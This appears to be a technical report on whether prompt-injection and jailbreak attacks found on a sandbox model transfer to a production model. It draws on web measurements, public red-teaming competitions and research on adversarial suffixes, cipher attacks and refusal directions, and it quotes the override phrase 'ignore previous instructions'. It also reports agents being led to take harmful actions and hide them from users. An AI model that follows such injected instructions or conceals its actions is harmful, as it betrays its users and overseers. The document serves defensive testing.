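Khodayari and colleagues made the broadest published measurement of real injections. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, archived in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and reviewed the matches in groups or individually. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Results from two services that scan the internet for connected devices brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates account for 95% of them.

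| Apparent aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output gibberish | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose visitors that are bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, site or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

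The shares add up to more than 100% because some injections have several aims. Many of the "attackers" are website owners who want to keep scrapers away.

Data theft is more common in public probe sets than in the attacks found on the web. It makes up 11 of the 56 attacks in *INFUSE*, and 5 of Maiorano's 17 chatbot probes target the system prompt, planted secrets or personal data. These probes are still worth keeping, because one theft can do more harm than a thousand pages of gibberish. The web archive is also an imperfect guide for a support chatbot, because it leaves out most pages behind a login. The few theft attempts that Khodayari and colleagues found mainly targeted customer-support agents.

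Google's sweep, published in April 2026, found a similar mix of pranks and attempts to influence search results or deter AI visitors, plus a few crude attempts at theft or destruction. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Both studies searched for known phrases, so they could find only attacks with similar wording. That probably explains much of Khodayari and colleagues' finding that 99% of injections try to override the model's task directly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for hidden text instead. They examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged about 1%, although manual checks suggest that roughly one flag in seven was wrong. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions, only lists of skills or invented experience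 in white or tiny type, meant to make the applicant look better to software that reads the file. Applicants were doing this in 2019, before companies commonly used language models for screening. People may disagree about whether a hidden list of skills is a prompt injection, but it manipulates the system, and a rule that looks for "ignore previous instructions" won't find it.

Determined attackers also use a different mix of techniques from public probes. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared the techniques in 4,663 attack templates from public datasets with those in 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Obfuscation, such as encoding the text, appeared in 69% of the competition attacks and 5% of the public templates. Text made to look as if it came from a trusted source appeared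 in 76% and 35%, and social pressure in 67% and 29%. This is only one competition, and of the 13 publicly disclosed incidents that Damianakis and Psounis analysed, only one or two used obfuscation. Still, a sandbox that uses only public probes probably understates the risk from someone who can see the defence and keep trying.

### Two warnings from 2010

Security researchers faced these problems long before chatbots. For *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010), Doupé, Cova and Vigna built a vulnerable web application and ran eleven automated scanners on it. Navigating the application was as hard for the scanners as recognising a vulnerability, and they missed whole classes of vulnerability. A scan that reports nothing may not have reached the vulnerable part of the application.

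In the same year, Sommer and Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* why network operators rarely used the machine-learning intrusion detectors that did well in research. They argued that real traffic varies far more than laboratory data and that errors have serious consequences when attacks are rare. Machine learning is also better at recognising things like those in its training data than at spotting something new.

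The résumé study suggests that this still holds. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them with hidden injections. PromptGuard caught 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor caught 7. DataSentinel caught 87, but it flagged more than 90% of all the résumés. The test is somewhat unfair to these three detectors, because the 100 positives were résumés that both of the researchers' own detectors had already flagged. But the researchers' detectors also have an advantage unrelated to the test set, because they compare what a person sees on the page with what the software extracts, so the wording of the hidden text matters less.

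### An inventory for an imaginary support assistant

Suppose a furniture retailer wants to protect its customer-support assistant with rules written from a sandbox chatbot. All the entries below are invented.

| Item | Sandbox | Production | Effect on the sandbox result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Small model, fixed version | Another vendor's larger model, updated without notice | Unknown until measured |
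| Sampling settings | One attempt per probe | Customers can retry as often as they like | Understates risk |
| System prompt | Two sentences | Three pages, with refund rules and a warning about injected instructions | Overstates risk for most attacks, understates it for attempts to extract the prompt |
| Tools and permissions | Can only talk | Looks up orders, remembers past chats, refunds up to £50 without approval | Understates risk |
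| Agent software | Short script | Commercial support platform that turns emails into plain text | Could go either way; replay the successful and the failed probes |
| Existing filters | None | Filter on typed messages but not on attachments | Overstates risk for typed attacks only |
| Log format | Full text of every exchange | First 500 characters of the customer's message, in a different log system | Understates risk, because rules miss attachments and long messages |
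| Ordinary traffic | None | 20,000 messages a day in four languages | No information on false alarms |
| Attackers | 17 public probes, typed in English | Customers who want undeserved refunds, some with hidden text in attached invoices | Understates risk, because no probe asks for a refund |

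## Measuring which attacks succeed on each model

The furniture retailer's inventory lists the effect of a different model as "unknown until measured". To measure it, a team runs the same probes against both models and compares the identifiers of the probes that succeed on each. Comparing only the two success rates is easier, but it can't show whether the same attacks succeeded on both.

### Bypassed set, transfer rate and overlap

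For this comparison, the team changes only the target model and keeps the system prompt, tools, agent software and filters the same. It also records every setting that affects which probes count as successes, because a bypassed set is hard to interpret without those settings.

The rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded can affect the measured success rate more than the model does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and judged the replies in several ways. Attacks written in languages with little training text succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by keyword matching, but 2.7% of the time when judged by a language model with detailed scoring instructions. The choice of judge therefore determines whether a bypassed set includes nearly all of these attacks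 or almost none.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark of indirect injections. A single attempt on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with the 38% expected if the attempts were independent. This is probably because some attacks fail however often the attacker repeats them, while others work fairly regularly. A team therefore can't calculate the success rate after retries from the single-attempt rate, and it should give both models the same number of attempts.

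Suppose a team fires 100 probes at sandbox model A and production model B, with these invented results:

| | Succeeds on B | Fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on A | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Fails on A | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The transfer rate is 12 of 40 (30%) from A to B and 12 of 15 (80%) from B to A. Overlap, which is the same in both directions, is the number of shared attacks divided by the number that succeed on at least one model, here 12 of 43 (28%).

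The rate from A to B shows how much of the sandbox result matters in production, where 28 of the 40 attacks found in the sandbox fail. The rate from B to A shows how much of production's weakness sandbox testing finds. Here it found 12 of the 15 attacks that work on B. To check whether its rules cover production, a team needs the rate from B to A, although people who ask whether sandbox findings "transfer" usually mean the rate from A to B.

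Both transfer rates have the same numerator, the number of attacks that succeed on both models, so their ratio depends only on how many attacks succeed on each model. Model A has 2.7 times as many successful attacks as model B, so the rate from B to A is 2.7 times the rate from A to B. This would be true even if the models shared only one attack. Unequal transfer rates are therefore not evidence that robust models fail in a special way.

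If success on A had nothing to do with success on B, about 6 probes (40% of 15) would succeed on both, compared with the 12 that did. If every attack that works on B also worked on A, the overlap would be 15 of 40, or 38%, so the observed 28% is fairly high for these two models. The counts are small, so the transfer rates are very uncertain, with 95% Wilson intervals of 18–45% from A to B and 55–93% from B to A.

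VulnBot's repeat runs showed that the same model can give different results each time. If each of 100 probes works half the time, the successful probes from two single-attempt runs would overlap by only about 33%. A team should run model A twice and compare the overlap between A and B with the overlap between A's two runs.

### Equal success rates, different failures

If 40 of 100 probes succeed on each of two models, the same 40 may succeed on both, or the two sets may have no probes in common. Each model's success rate is 40% either way, so comparing the rates can't distinguish these cases.

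A comparison that uses garak shows how large the difference can be. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, ran 35 of garak's attack modules on three pairs of open models. Each pair has an ordinary model and one that its developer trained to reason step by step before answering. The two Qwen models, from Alibaba, had almost the same average success rate, 38.83% for the ordinary one and 39.08% for the reasoning one. The rates by category look very different:

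| Attack category | Modules | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (ordinary) | QwQ-32B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN and similar role-play | 17 | 26.1% | 31.3% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 88.6% | 61.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Codes that control a terminal | 2 | 55.4% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| Tree of attacks | 1 | 40.7% | 81.5% |

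In a tree of attacks, software generates many versions of a jailbreak and keeps improving the most promising ones. An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a request. A team with the ordinary Qwen model in its sandbox would find no working suffix attacks, so it would have no reason to write a rule for them. If production used the reasoning model, about two in five suffix attacks would succeed.

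The suffix and tree results rest on few replies. The tree percentages for all six models are multiples of 1/27, so each probably comes from 27 replies, and 81.5% against 40.7% would be 22 successes against 11. The pattern also reverses in the Llama pair, so it isn't a general effect of reasoning. Suffixes succeeded 0% of the time on the reasoning model and 23.1% on the other, and the tree of attacks succeeded 25.9% and 48.1% of the time.

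Two models can't share more successful prompts in a category than the more resistant model has, so the success rates in each category limit how much the two sets of successful prompts can overlap. If each of the 35 modules counts equally, the overlap between the two Qwen models is at most 76%. It could be far lower, but Krishna and colleagues don't report which individual prompts succeeded on both.

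*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compares 13 jailbreak methods on ten models, provides a second pair of models with nearly equal averages. The methods succeeded 23.2% of the time on average against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. But ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside a task that looks harmless, succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude and 27.0% on Gemini. GPTFuzzer, which makes many variations of ready-made jailbreak templates, succeeded 1.0% of the time on Claude and 64.0% on Gemini. Several of the methods adapt their prompts to the model under attack, so the figures measure the success of each method rather than of a fixed set of probes.

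Some of the differences between models come from chance during training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models, one for each combination of 25 training data mixtures, three random seeds for the main training run (pretraining) and two for the later training that includes safety. A seed determines random choices such as the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. They sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

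Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed changed but the data stayed the same, and to 0.779 when the data changed too. The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds, compared with 67% of pairs where only the later seed differed. Changing the data affected how often a model failed much more than which prompts it failed on.

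A correlation of 0.811 is still high. The tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model worked 93% as often on a model with a new pretraining seed. So a large, varied collection of jailbreaks would give similar results on both models, but the most effective attack would often differ between them. The models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than most production models, and nobody has run this experiment at production scale.

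### Six web agents and the same 630 attacks

To calculate overlap, researchers need to run the same attacks on every model. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with six models in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. Each model acted as an agent on copies of six websites, including Gmail and Amazon, and was given 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up a calendar event. The researchers planted text in places that other users can edit, such as an event's location, to persuade the agent to click a button or link to an attacker's site. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked. Combining 35 versions of the text with the 18 tasks gave 630 attacks.

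For each of six models, Korgul and colleagues report the share of attacks that succeeded on it and also worked on each of the other five. The underlying counts can be calculated from those percentages. The last column below, which is not in their paper, gives the highest average transfer rate each model could have had, given how many attacks succeeded on the others.

| Model | Successes out of 630 | Average transfer to the other five | Highest possible average |
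|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 (13%) | 82.5% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 (17%) | 70.4% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 128 (20%) | 68.9% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 (27%) | 55.0% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 (30%) | 51.1% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 (43%) | 39.1% | 49% |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks that work on the most robust model transfer widely, while those that work on weaker models transfer poorly. Most of this difference follows from how many attacks succeed on each model. Only 80 attacks work on GPT-5, so at most 80 of the 273 that work on DeepSeek-R1, or 29%, could transfer to it. Each model's average transfer rate was between 72% and 83% of the highest possible given these limits. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest transfer rate but the second-highest percentage of its possible maximum, at 79%.

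Of the attacks that succeeded on GPT-5, 82.5% also worked on the average other model, compared with the roughly 28% expected if successes on different models were unrelated. Some of this overlap probably comes from the web pages rather than the models, since buttons produced 77.5% of all successes and 77 of the 80 on GPT-5.

Models with similar success rates still differed a lot in which attacks worked on them. Of the attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-OSS-120B, 115 (46%) worked on both, 77 only on Gemini and 56 only on GPT-OSS. If a team tested one of these models in a sandbox and used the successful attacks to choose rules for the other in production, the sandbox tests would miss between about a third and two-fifths of the attacks that work in production.

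A low attack success rate can be misleading, as it may be for Llama 4 Maverick. Fewer attacks worked on it than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its attacks transferred almost as widely as those of a robust model. But when not under attack, it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, compared with Claude's 83%. Many attacks may therefore have failed because the agent never got far enough to click anything.

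Korgul and colleagues ran the full set once and a sample of 120 attacks three times. The total success rate varied by less than 3% across the three runs, but they don't report how many individual attacks changed from success to failure.

### Two public competitions

In the two largest studies of transfer, people wrote the attacks by hand for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as a shopping assistant that must not sell a gun to a 14-year-old. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the organisers selected 4,700 of these to run on 19 models.

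Attacks that worked on more robust models tended to transfer more widely, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Some models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks from almost every source. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, one of the organisers puts the transfer rate at 15 to 50%, depending on the model, and concludes that an injection that works elsewhere "probably affects your agent deployment as well". That conclusion is fair for an attacker with a few dozen injections but too strong for a single one, which at those rates is at least as likely to fail as to work.

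*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports a later competition that covered only injections hidden in content the agent reads. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, also hide this from the user in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

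The organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on the 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models. The organisers released 95 Qwen attacks that had failed on every closed model, meaning every model available only through its developer's service.

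Set sizes can't explain all of this. If successes on different models were unrelated, every group of attacks would succeed equally often against a given target. Against Opus 4.5, success rates ranged from 0% for attacks from Qwen3 VL, through 1–5% for attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, to more than 10% for attacks from Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that worked on one robust model were more likely to work on another.

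The competition probably overstates transfer, as Dziemian and colleagues warn, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. If someone beats Opus 4.5 and then uses the same text to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the collection records the text as a success on both. Copies of one idea can also count as many attacks. For example, 63 nearly identical attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models came from one participant, whose template told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel.

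The organisers also replayed each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed on the model where they had originally succeeded. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If only about half of the Opus attacks work a second time on Opus, a transfer rate of 44–81% to other models looks much closer to complete transfer. There were only 44 Opus attacks, so each percentage is uncertain by 12 to 15 points either way.

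### A transfer ratio that ignores which attacks succeed

Xu and colleagues instead measure what they call the transfer ratio. For each jailbreak method, they write prompts against a source model, run them on a different target model, and divide the success rate on the target by the success rate on the source. The average ratio ranges from 0.14 for CipherChat, which writes the request in a cipher, to 2.62 for DrAttack.

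Unlike a transfer rate, this ratio can exceed 1, because it compares the number of successful attacks on each model regardless of whether the same prompts succeeded. In the 100-probe example, the ratio from B to A is 40 divided by 15, or 2.67, whether the models share 12 successful attacks or none. Xu and colleagues suggest that ratios above 1 arise when the source model is more cautious than the target, so prompts that fail on the source still work on the target.

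The average transfer ratio of 2.62 is probably also high largely because a few of the denominators are very small. The study's main table gives DrAttack success rates of 49.5% on DeepSeek-V3, 2.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 37.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and 15.5% on Llama-3-8B, its four source models. Those rates average 26%, while the prompts succeeded on the targets 11.4% of the time. But dividing a modest success rate on the target by Claude's 2.5% gives a very large ratio, which raises the average. DrAttack had the highest transfer ratio but was among the weaker methods after transfer. LLM-Adaptive, which adjusts a prompt until the model starts its reply with a word such as "Sure", had a ratio of only 0.46 but succeeded on targets 43.4% of the time, more than any other method.

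### Is a robust model's bypassed set a subset of a weaker model's?

Korgul and colleagues describe the attacks that beat GPT-5 as an "approximate subset" of those that beat weaker models. If this held generally, a team could test a weak model in its sandbox and expect nearly every attack that works on a stronger model to work there too, along with many that fail on the stronger model.

This roughly holds in their data, where between 74% and 90% of the attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also worked on each other model. The results of the two competitions fit the same pattern, as do those in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026). In that paper, conversational jailbreaks from a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 92.0% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model, while attacks from other models did much worse on a 120-billion-parameter one.

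A "strong" model in this pattern is a robust one, on which few attacks succeed, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more robust. Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between robustness and capability, size or the amount of computing a model does before answering. GPT-4.5 is about ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on benchmarks of ability, but it wasn't proportionally harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation of −0.31 between scores on a hard science test and attack success, which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. So a team can't tell from a model's benchmark scores, price or size whether its bypassed set will be the larger or the smaller one.

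Some attacks work better on the model that is more robust overall. The 13 methods that Xu and colleagues tested succeeded on average 59.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but CipherChat succeeded 9.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 42.5% on Claude. A likely reason is that a model must be able to read a cipher before it can obey a request written in one, which would also fit garak's old result that ChatGPT was more vulnerable to encoded text than an early GPT-3 variant. ReNeLLM succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude but never on Qwen2.5-Max, which was less robust than Claude overall.

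A newer model from the same developer can also be more vulnerable to a particular attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five automated judges rule the reply harmful. Persuasion, which uses a single message, succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.1 it succeeded almost as often as a full tree of attacks, which takes far more effort. A team that had tested only Fable 5 might reasonably have given persuasion a low priority.

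### Replays on models from 2026

Attacks tuned automatically to one model can fail almost completely on others. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG, an automated search for adversarial suffixes, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Suffixes tuned to a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, and those tuned to work across tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time. Both kinds succeeded between about 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older claim that such strings are "highly transferable", which Derczynski and colleagues repeat, doesn't hold for these suffixes outside the Qwen family.

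*Heads of Security* (2026) replayed attacks on newer models, with more mixed results. The researchers used trial and error to train a language model to write injections that beat GPT-OSS-20B, then tested its injections on other models with 100 new goals. The attacker trained against a version with a defence called SecAlign succeeded 91% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 75% on GPT-OSS-120B, but at most 3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, the GPT-5 variants and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

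These figures show that one version change can turn an attack that nearly always works into one that nearly always fails. A team that updated from Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 might not expect this, because the two models have nearly the same name. From December, Gemini API requests for 2.5 Flash, which VulnBot uses, will go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The figures don't show what would happen to VulnBot's 17 probes, because the attacks are different.

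The same study warns against treating the low figures as proof of robustness. The attacker practised only on GPT-OSS-20B and never adapted to the models that resisted it. An attacker who practised on Claude Haiku 4.5 might do much better. A low transfer rate shows that these attacks rarely work on the new model, but not how hard it would be to find ones that do.

### What a weak model in the sandbox can find

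Korgul and colleagues point out that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones. A defender with a fixed set of probes would do better to test them on the weakest model. Of the attacks that worked on each of the other five models, 76% to 89% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, the weakest, so a sandbox built on it would have found most of them. A sandbox built on GPT-5 would have found only 71 of the 273 attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

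A sandbox running a more vulnerable model can produce many findings that don't apply to production. If production ran GPT-5, 202 of the 273 attacks that worked in the DeepSeek-R1 sandbox would fail there. The team would still have to review them all, and each extra detection rule could raise false alarms. Running the 273 on a test copy of the production system would show which ones work there, but would miss the 9 attacks that worked on GPT-5 and failed on DeepSeek-R1. Finding those requires running all 630 attacks.

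A weak model is a poor choice for developing new attacks because a search, whether by hand or with software, usually stops when an attack works, and on a weak model that happens early. The attacks on Qwen3 VL and the suffixes from Qwen3-4B came from this kind of search, and they almost never worked on the most robust models. If the production model is more robust than the sandbox model, a search in the sandbox will mostly produce attacks that fail in production, and the team will have no examples of the harder attacks that its rules most need to catch. Testers should therefore develop new attacks on the production model or on one at least as robust.

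## Choosing which models to test on: what predicts transfer

A team often can't send thousands of probes to its production model. The vendor may limit requests or suspend accounts that send attacks, and next year's production model may not exist yet. The team then has to test on stand-ins, and a poor choice can mislead it badly, as the replays on Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 Flash-Lite showed. Research on why attacks transfer gives some guidance on which stand-ins to trust.

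### Strong attacks and similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether the strength of a jailbreak and the similarity between two models predict transfer. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 10,329 prompts (33 jailbreak methods applied to 313 harmful requests) ten times.

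Another language model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A prompt's strength on the source model is the average of its ten scores. On the target model, the prompt succeeds if its highest score is at least 0.5. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1, so a single attempt would have been almost useless for measuring the prompt's strength.

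To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's internal state (a long list of numbers) four-fifths of the way through its layers. Within each model, they linked every instruction to the 100 others with the closest internal states. The similarity score is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If the models share 50 of the 100 links for every instruction, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Scores above 0.5 were rare.

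They then paired prompts that succeeded on the target with prompts that failed on it, and measured how often the successful prompt had been the stronger of the two on the source. Chance would give 50%, and a perfect ranking 100%. Strength on the source predicted success on the target better when the two models were more similar, and no highly similar pair had weak transfer by this measure. Dissimilar pairs varied, so low similarity doesn't rule out transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

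This measure depends on how the attacks rank, not on how many succeed. If 4,000 prompts work on the stand-in and 100 on the production model, the prediction can be nearly perfect as long as those 100 were among the strongest on the stand-in. A team that can run only a few probes on its production model should therefore start with those that worked most reliably on a similar stand-in, but it can't use the measure to estimate how many will succeed. The measure also averages the two directions of transfer, which can differ a lot.

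Similar models also tend to share training data and safety training, so the correlation doesn't show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore raised the similarity themselves. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them, and never sent the teacher a harmful request. Similarity between Gemma 2 27B and its student, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and two other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. After this training, attacks that were strong on the student transferred better to the teacher in all three pairs.

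This is good evidence that imitating a model's ordinary answers produces a better stand-in for it, but weaker evidence that internal similarity is the reason. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer showed a different pattern, perhaps because the researchers measured similarity at only one layer. The set of attacks also changed, because at each stage they counted only prompts that were then strong on the student. If training made the student harder to jailbreak, the remaining attacks would be stronger ones that transfer better anyway.

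The experiment should still worry defenders, because an attacker could prepare on a student model without ever sending the production model a suspicious request. Defenders can't assume that nobody is preparing an attack because their logs contain no suspicious requests.

### What a strong attack does inside the model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the properties that make an attack strong. They generated 100 adversarial suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open models, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests.

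Their analysis uses a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Earlier research found that adding this direction to the internal state makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppresses refusals. On most of the models, the best predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed the internal state away from refusal. With the other features at their averages, increasing this push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. On Vicuna, an older and easily jailbroken model, how strongly the request activated refusal without a suffix mattered more.

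Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over from one to the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. A team that stores each attack text with only one request may therefore label a working attack "blocked". It should pair each text with several requests.

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more robust model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. When they reworded requests to activate refusal more or less strongly, attack success changed in the expected direction, but the correlations were only −0.08 and −0.18. Their predictions also require access to the model's internal states, so a team can't compute them for a closed production model.

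### Why text attacks carry over between different models

Two models can behave alike while representing text differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show why this matters. Suppose one network has the internal state φ(x) for an input x and the output w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network has the internal state Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The Qs cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack that changes only the input has the same effect on both.

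If an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the internal state, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, which is usually different. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging change of its size for the first network, the second network's output is equally likely to move in the attacker's direction or the opposite one. The effect on the second network is typically about √(2/(πH)) times as large as on the first, where H is the number of values in the internal state. For 4,096 values, this is about 1.2%.

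Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments mostly fit this account. Attacks on the internal states of language models almost never worked on independently developed models. They did work across one Llama model and 12 fine-tuned copies of it, which had received some further training. The internal states of these 13 versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

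"Similar" therefore means different things in the two studies. A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so the two networks in the example would have the same neighbours and a perfect score on Angell and colleagues' measure. Most probes are text attacks, and that kind of similarity is enough for them to transfer, but attacks on internal states also need the values of those states to match closely.

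Image attacks may behave more like attacks on internal states. In many models that accept images, an added component converts the picture into numbers for the language model, and Gupta and colleagues found that these numbers differed greatly from model to model. They give this as the reason earlier studies could not transfer image jailbreaks. A team whose assistant accepts pictures should therefore test image attacks on the production model itself, because an attack's failure on a stand-in is very weak evidence that it will fail in production.

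For text attacks, transfer depends mostly on the language model inside the product. When the same researchers built text suffixes on pairs of image-reading models and tried them on 14 others, success ranged from 0% to 100%. It tended to be higher when the target's language model came from the same family as those the suffixes were built on, while the image component made little difference.

Sharing a pretraining run seems to matter more for transfer than sharing training data. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, small models failed on nearly the same prompts only if they came from the same pretraining run. Repeating a run with the same data and seed barely increased the overlap. If this holds for larger models, a fine-tuned copy of the production model is a good stand-in for it, but a newly pretrained model from the same vendor may be hardly better than a competitor's.

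### Attacks that need a capable model

A weak model can appear safe because it can't do what an attack requires, as may have happened with the cipher attack CipherChat on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Other attacks may require the model to translate a rare language or use several tools in the right order.

Scoring often doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a request from one that fails to understand it. Angell and colleagues' prompts included requests in ROT13 (a simple letter-substitution code) and base64, and their judge gave a low score to any reply that was not both harmful and useful. A refusal would therefore score the same as nonsense. This is the right way to score harm, but a team that records both results as "blocked" may conclude that its sandbox model resists encoded attacks when the model can't read them.

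A team can check whether the sandbox model has the skill a probe needs by giving it a harmless task that uses the same skill, such as an encoded question about the weather or an ordinary order lookup with the same tools. If the model fails, the team should record "not tested" for the probes that depend on that skill. A more capable model that passes won't necessarily be more vulnerable, since it may also be better at recognising what an encoded request asks for.

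### Small models as an early warning

If attacks on a large model also work on a small one, a company could run each prompt through the small model first and watch for bad replies. To test this, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, wrote jailbreaks against three large models, including Llama 3 70B, and sent them to six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters.

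The results depended heavily on the attack method. Suffixes from GCG, the automated search described above, had a transfer rate of up to 88% on the smallest models but did much worse on others of similar size. Prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak text over many rounds, peaked at 53% and mostly stayed below 20%. These figures may understate transfer, because the published formula counts prompts that worked on both models as a share of all prompts, so a low figure can also mean that the attack rarely worked on the large model.

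In the resulting safeguard, the small model drafts 20 replies to each incoming prompt, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 checks them. If it flags at least four of the 20 (more than 15%) as unsafe, the system blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model. Compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone, the best-performing version reduced missed GCG attacks by 57% but missed AutoDAN attacks by only 8%. The headline average of 32% is far from both figures. Both systems passed 98% of harmless prompts. At that rate, the furniture retailer in the earlier example, which receives 20,000 messages a day, would wrongly block about 400 of them.

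The safeguard probably misses other kinds of attack too. Jailbreaks about fraud and illegal drugs generally transferred less well than those about hacking or violence. A small model that can't decode a message will also draft harmless nonsense, and an injection that asks for an undeserved refund may produce drafts that no safety classifier flags as harmful. Cai and colleagues argue that attackers would struggle to write prompts that work on the large model but not the small one, because the two models split text into different units. They did not test this, and an attack that is too hard for the small model would not need to be specially written to fail on it.

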